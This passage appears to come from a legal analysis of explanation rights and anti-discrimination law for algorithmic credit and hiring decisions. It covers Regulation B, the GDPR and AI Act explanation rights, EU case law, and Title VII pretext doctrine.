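Two lawsuits challenge the change. One plaintiff in the first helps lenders detect and explain bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it has applied since July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides have until January 12, 2027 to finish their written arguments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second lawsuit in October, according to Rouzer's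 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

For now, a bank probably doesn't violate Regulation B if its model learned from old loan records to mark down graduates of women's colleges and nobody intended this. An accurate notice would name the college, but the applicant would have no claim under the regulation. Using sex directly is different, because the commentary treats disparate treatment as illegal even without conscious intent. The Fair Housing Act also still covers disparate impact for mortgages, and some state laws cover it for other loans.

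### Explanations on request in the European Union

Under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An applicant who is refused credit may therefore have a right to information from the agency as well as the lender.

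In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

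The judgment requires a company to describe accurately what it did, but the Court didn't specify which changes to a person's data the company has to report, so fairwashing is still possible. By writing "Had you owed £8,500", the bank tells its applicant how a change in her data would have changed the result, but doesn't mention her sex. A court might still find this letter inadequate, because the deduction for women is one of the principles that the bank applied. But the applicant would have to suspect the deduction before she could bring that complaint.

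The judgment also requires a company that claims the details are trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can then check the explanation against the model, but only after someone has complained.

Article 86 of the EU's *AI Act* (2024) adds a second right. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision seriously affects a person and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection right, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already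 provide the same right.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but it depends on rules in another chapter that define which systems are high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, but did not propose a new date for Article 86. If only those rules were postponed, it would be unclear which systems Article 86 covers, so an applicant can't rely on the August date alone.

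Organisations must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, according to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026). Hummel and colleagues note that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. Article 86, for example, doesn't set a minimum level of faithfulness or require anyone to test an explanation before the applicant receives it. The Act requires developers to examine their data for bias, but not to send the results to rejected applicants.

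### Pretext in American employment law

The main American law on discrimination at work, Title VII of the *Civil Rights Act* (1964), doesn't require employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. But once an applicant has made a plausible case of discrimination, courts test the reason the employer gives. Lawyers call a reason that covers up discrimination a pretext.

The doctrine comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had lost his job at an aircraft company and then taken part in an illegal protest against it. When he reapplied, the company rejected him, citing the protest. The Supreme Court held that Green must have a chance to show that this reason was a pretext. It said that evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious would be especially relevant. Green had taken part in the protest,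 so a reason can be true and still be a pretext.

Courts usually proceed in three steps. The applicant first shows facts that suggest discrimination, for example that the employer rejected a qualified woman and kept looking for candidates. The employer then has to produce evidence of a legitimate and reasonably specific reason. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the employer doesn't have to prove that this reason motivated it. Finally, the applicant tries to prove that the reason is a pretext for discrimination. Under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a court that disbelieves the employer's reason may find discrimination but doesn't have to.

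An employer also can't defend itself by giving one true reason among several. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer violates Title VII if changing the employee's sex would have changed its decision, even if other factors contributed. If an employer used the bank's formula for hiring, it could truthfully cite debt as a reason for rejecting a woman and still lose, because a man with the same file would have scored 57.

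This test is easier to apply to a model than to a manager. A manager asked to reconsider the same application under a man's name would know about the lawsuit. An expert with access to the employer's model can rerun the application with a different name, as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. The expert would need the same version of the model, the same instructions, and enough runs to rule out random variation. Most of the language models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women and Black candidates, so some discrimination claims could come from men and White applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

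Under American credit law, too, treating applicants differently is unlawful if the lender's reason is a pretext, according to the Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary on Regulation B. But the pretext doctrine doesn't help much against an unintended proxy, because an employer whose model marks down certain colleges can give the college as its reason without hiding another motive. A rejected applicant would need to claim disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Since 2025, federal policy has been to avoid enforcing disparate-impact liability where possible, but applicants can still sue.

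### What a single explanation leaves out

All three bodies of law define direct discrimination by comparison. A lender may refuse a woman who owes £10,000, and an employer may reject someone who took part in an illegal protest, if they treat everyone else in the same situation the same way. The reasons for one refusal don't show how the lender or employer treated those other people.

The commentary on American credit law illustrates this gap with a lender that relaxes its standards for a White applicant but not for a similar applicant from a minority. The refused applicant would receive a notice that correctly gives debt as the principal reason, while the favoured applicant would receive a loan and no explanation. The evidence of discrimination is in the favoured applicant's file, which the refused applicant never sees.

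| What the lender does | Accurate reason in the letter | What else a reader needs to recognise discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts ten points from women | Debt and sex | Nothing |
| Marks down graduates of certain colleges | College | Which colleges have mostly female students, and how many men and women get loans |
| Waives its debt limit for some men | Debt | The files of men who got loans despite similar debts |

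Collecting many refusal letters doesn't fully solve the problem. The bank that awards one point for each hour worked would refuse 75 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men, and could truthfully write "working hours" on all 100 letters. A journalist who collected the letters would find that three-quarters of them went to women. But a bank that refused half the women and half the men would also send 75 letters to women and 25 to men if 150 women and 50 men had applied. To tell the two banks apart, the journalist would need to know how many men and women got loans, which the refusal letters don't show.

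The missing information may not exist, because American lenders must record the race, ethnicity and sex of many mortgage applicants but generally may not collect this information for other consumer loans, except in certain cases such as self-tests. Datta, Nissani and colleagues argue in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) that not collecting such data can support discrimination. The CFPB will also stop using disparate-impact statistics, which compare outcomes across groups, to identify discriminatory lending under the credit law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

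Europeans have a similar difficulty, because their right of access covers their own data, not other applicants' files. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else.

An important exception to the argument is the counterfactual "a man with your income and debts would have got the loan", which explains a single refusal by comparing the applicant with an imaginary man. No rule discussed here explicitly requires this explanation. Even if one did, the explanation would miss discrimination through proxies, and it wouldn't show that a loan officer had waived the rules for somebody else.

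### How individual reasons can still help

An applicant can still use individual reasons to contest a decision. If a notice gives debt as the reason and the bank still counts a loan she repaid last year, she can have the record corrected without knowing anything about other applicants. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people need an explanation to exercise their right to challenge an automated decision.

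A stated reason also shows which comparison to make. If the bank gives debt as its only reason, it should also have refused men who earned £42,000 and owed £10,000. Finding such men among its borrowers would be evidence that debt was not the whole reason. If the bank did not have to state a reason, it could wait to see which men the applicant found and then name whatever distinguished her from them. This is why pretext cases depend on the employer committing itself to a reason, and why an employer that later changes its reason weakens its defence.

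Explanations can therefore prompt a wider inquiry but can't replace one. A regulator who receives many complaints about the same college could ask the lender for approval rates. In *Meister*, the Court added that an employer's refusal to provide any information can count as evidence of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (C-109/88, 1989), it held that when employees can't understand a pay system and women show that they earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

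A law can also require the comparison directly. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit comparing the tools' results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Such an audit would show that the rule about working hours produces unequal results, but not why any particular woman was rejected.

How much an inquiry achieves also depends on what the law prohibits. Suppose a refusal letter cites the applicant's women's college as a reason, and an investigator finds that the lender approves far fewer women than men. In the EU, the lender would have to justify its use of the college. Under the version of Regulation B in force since July 2026, the investigator would also have to show that someone intended the college to be a proxy for sex.
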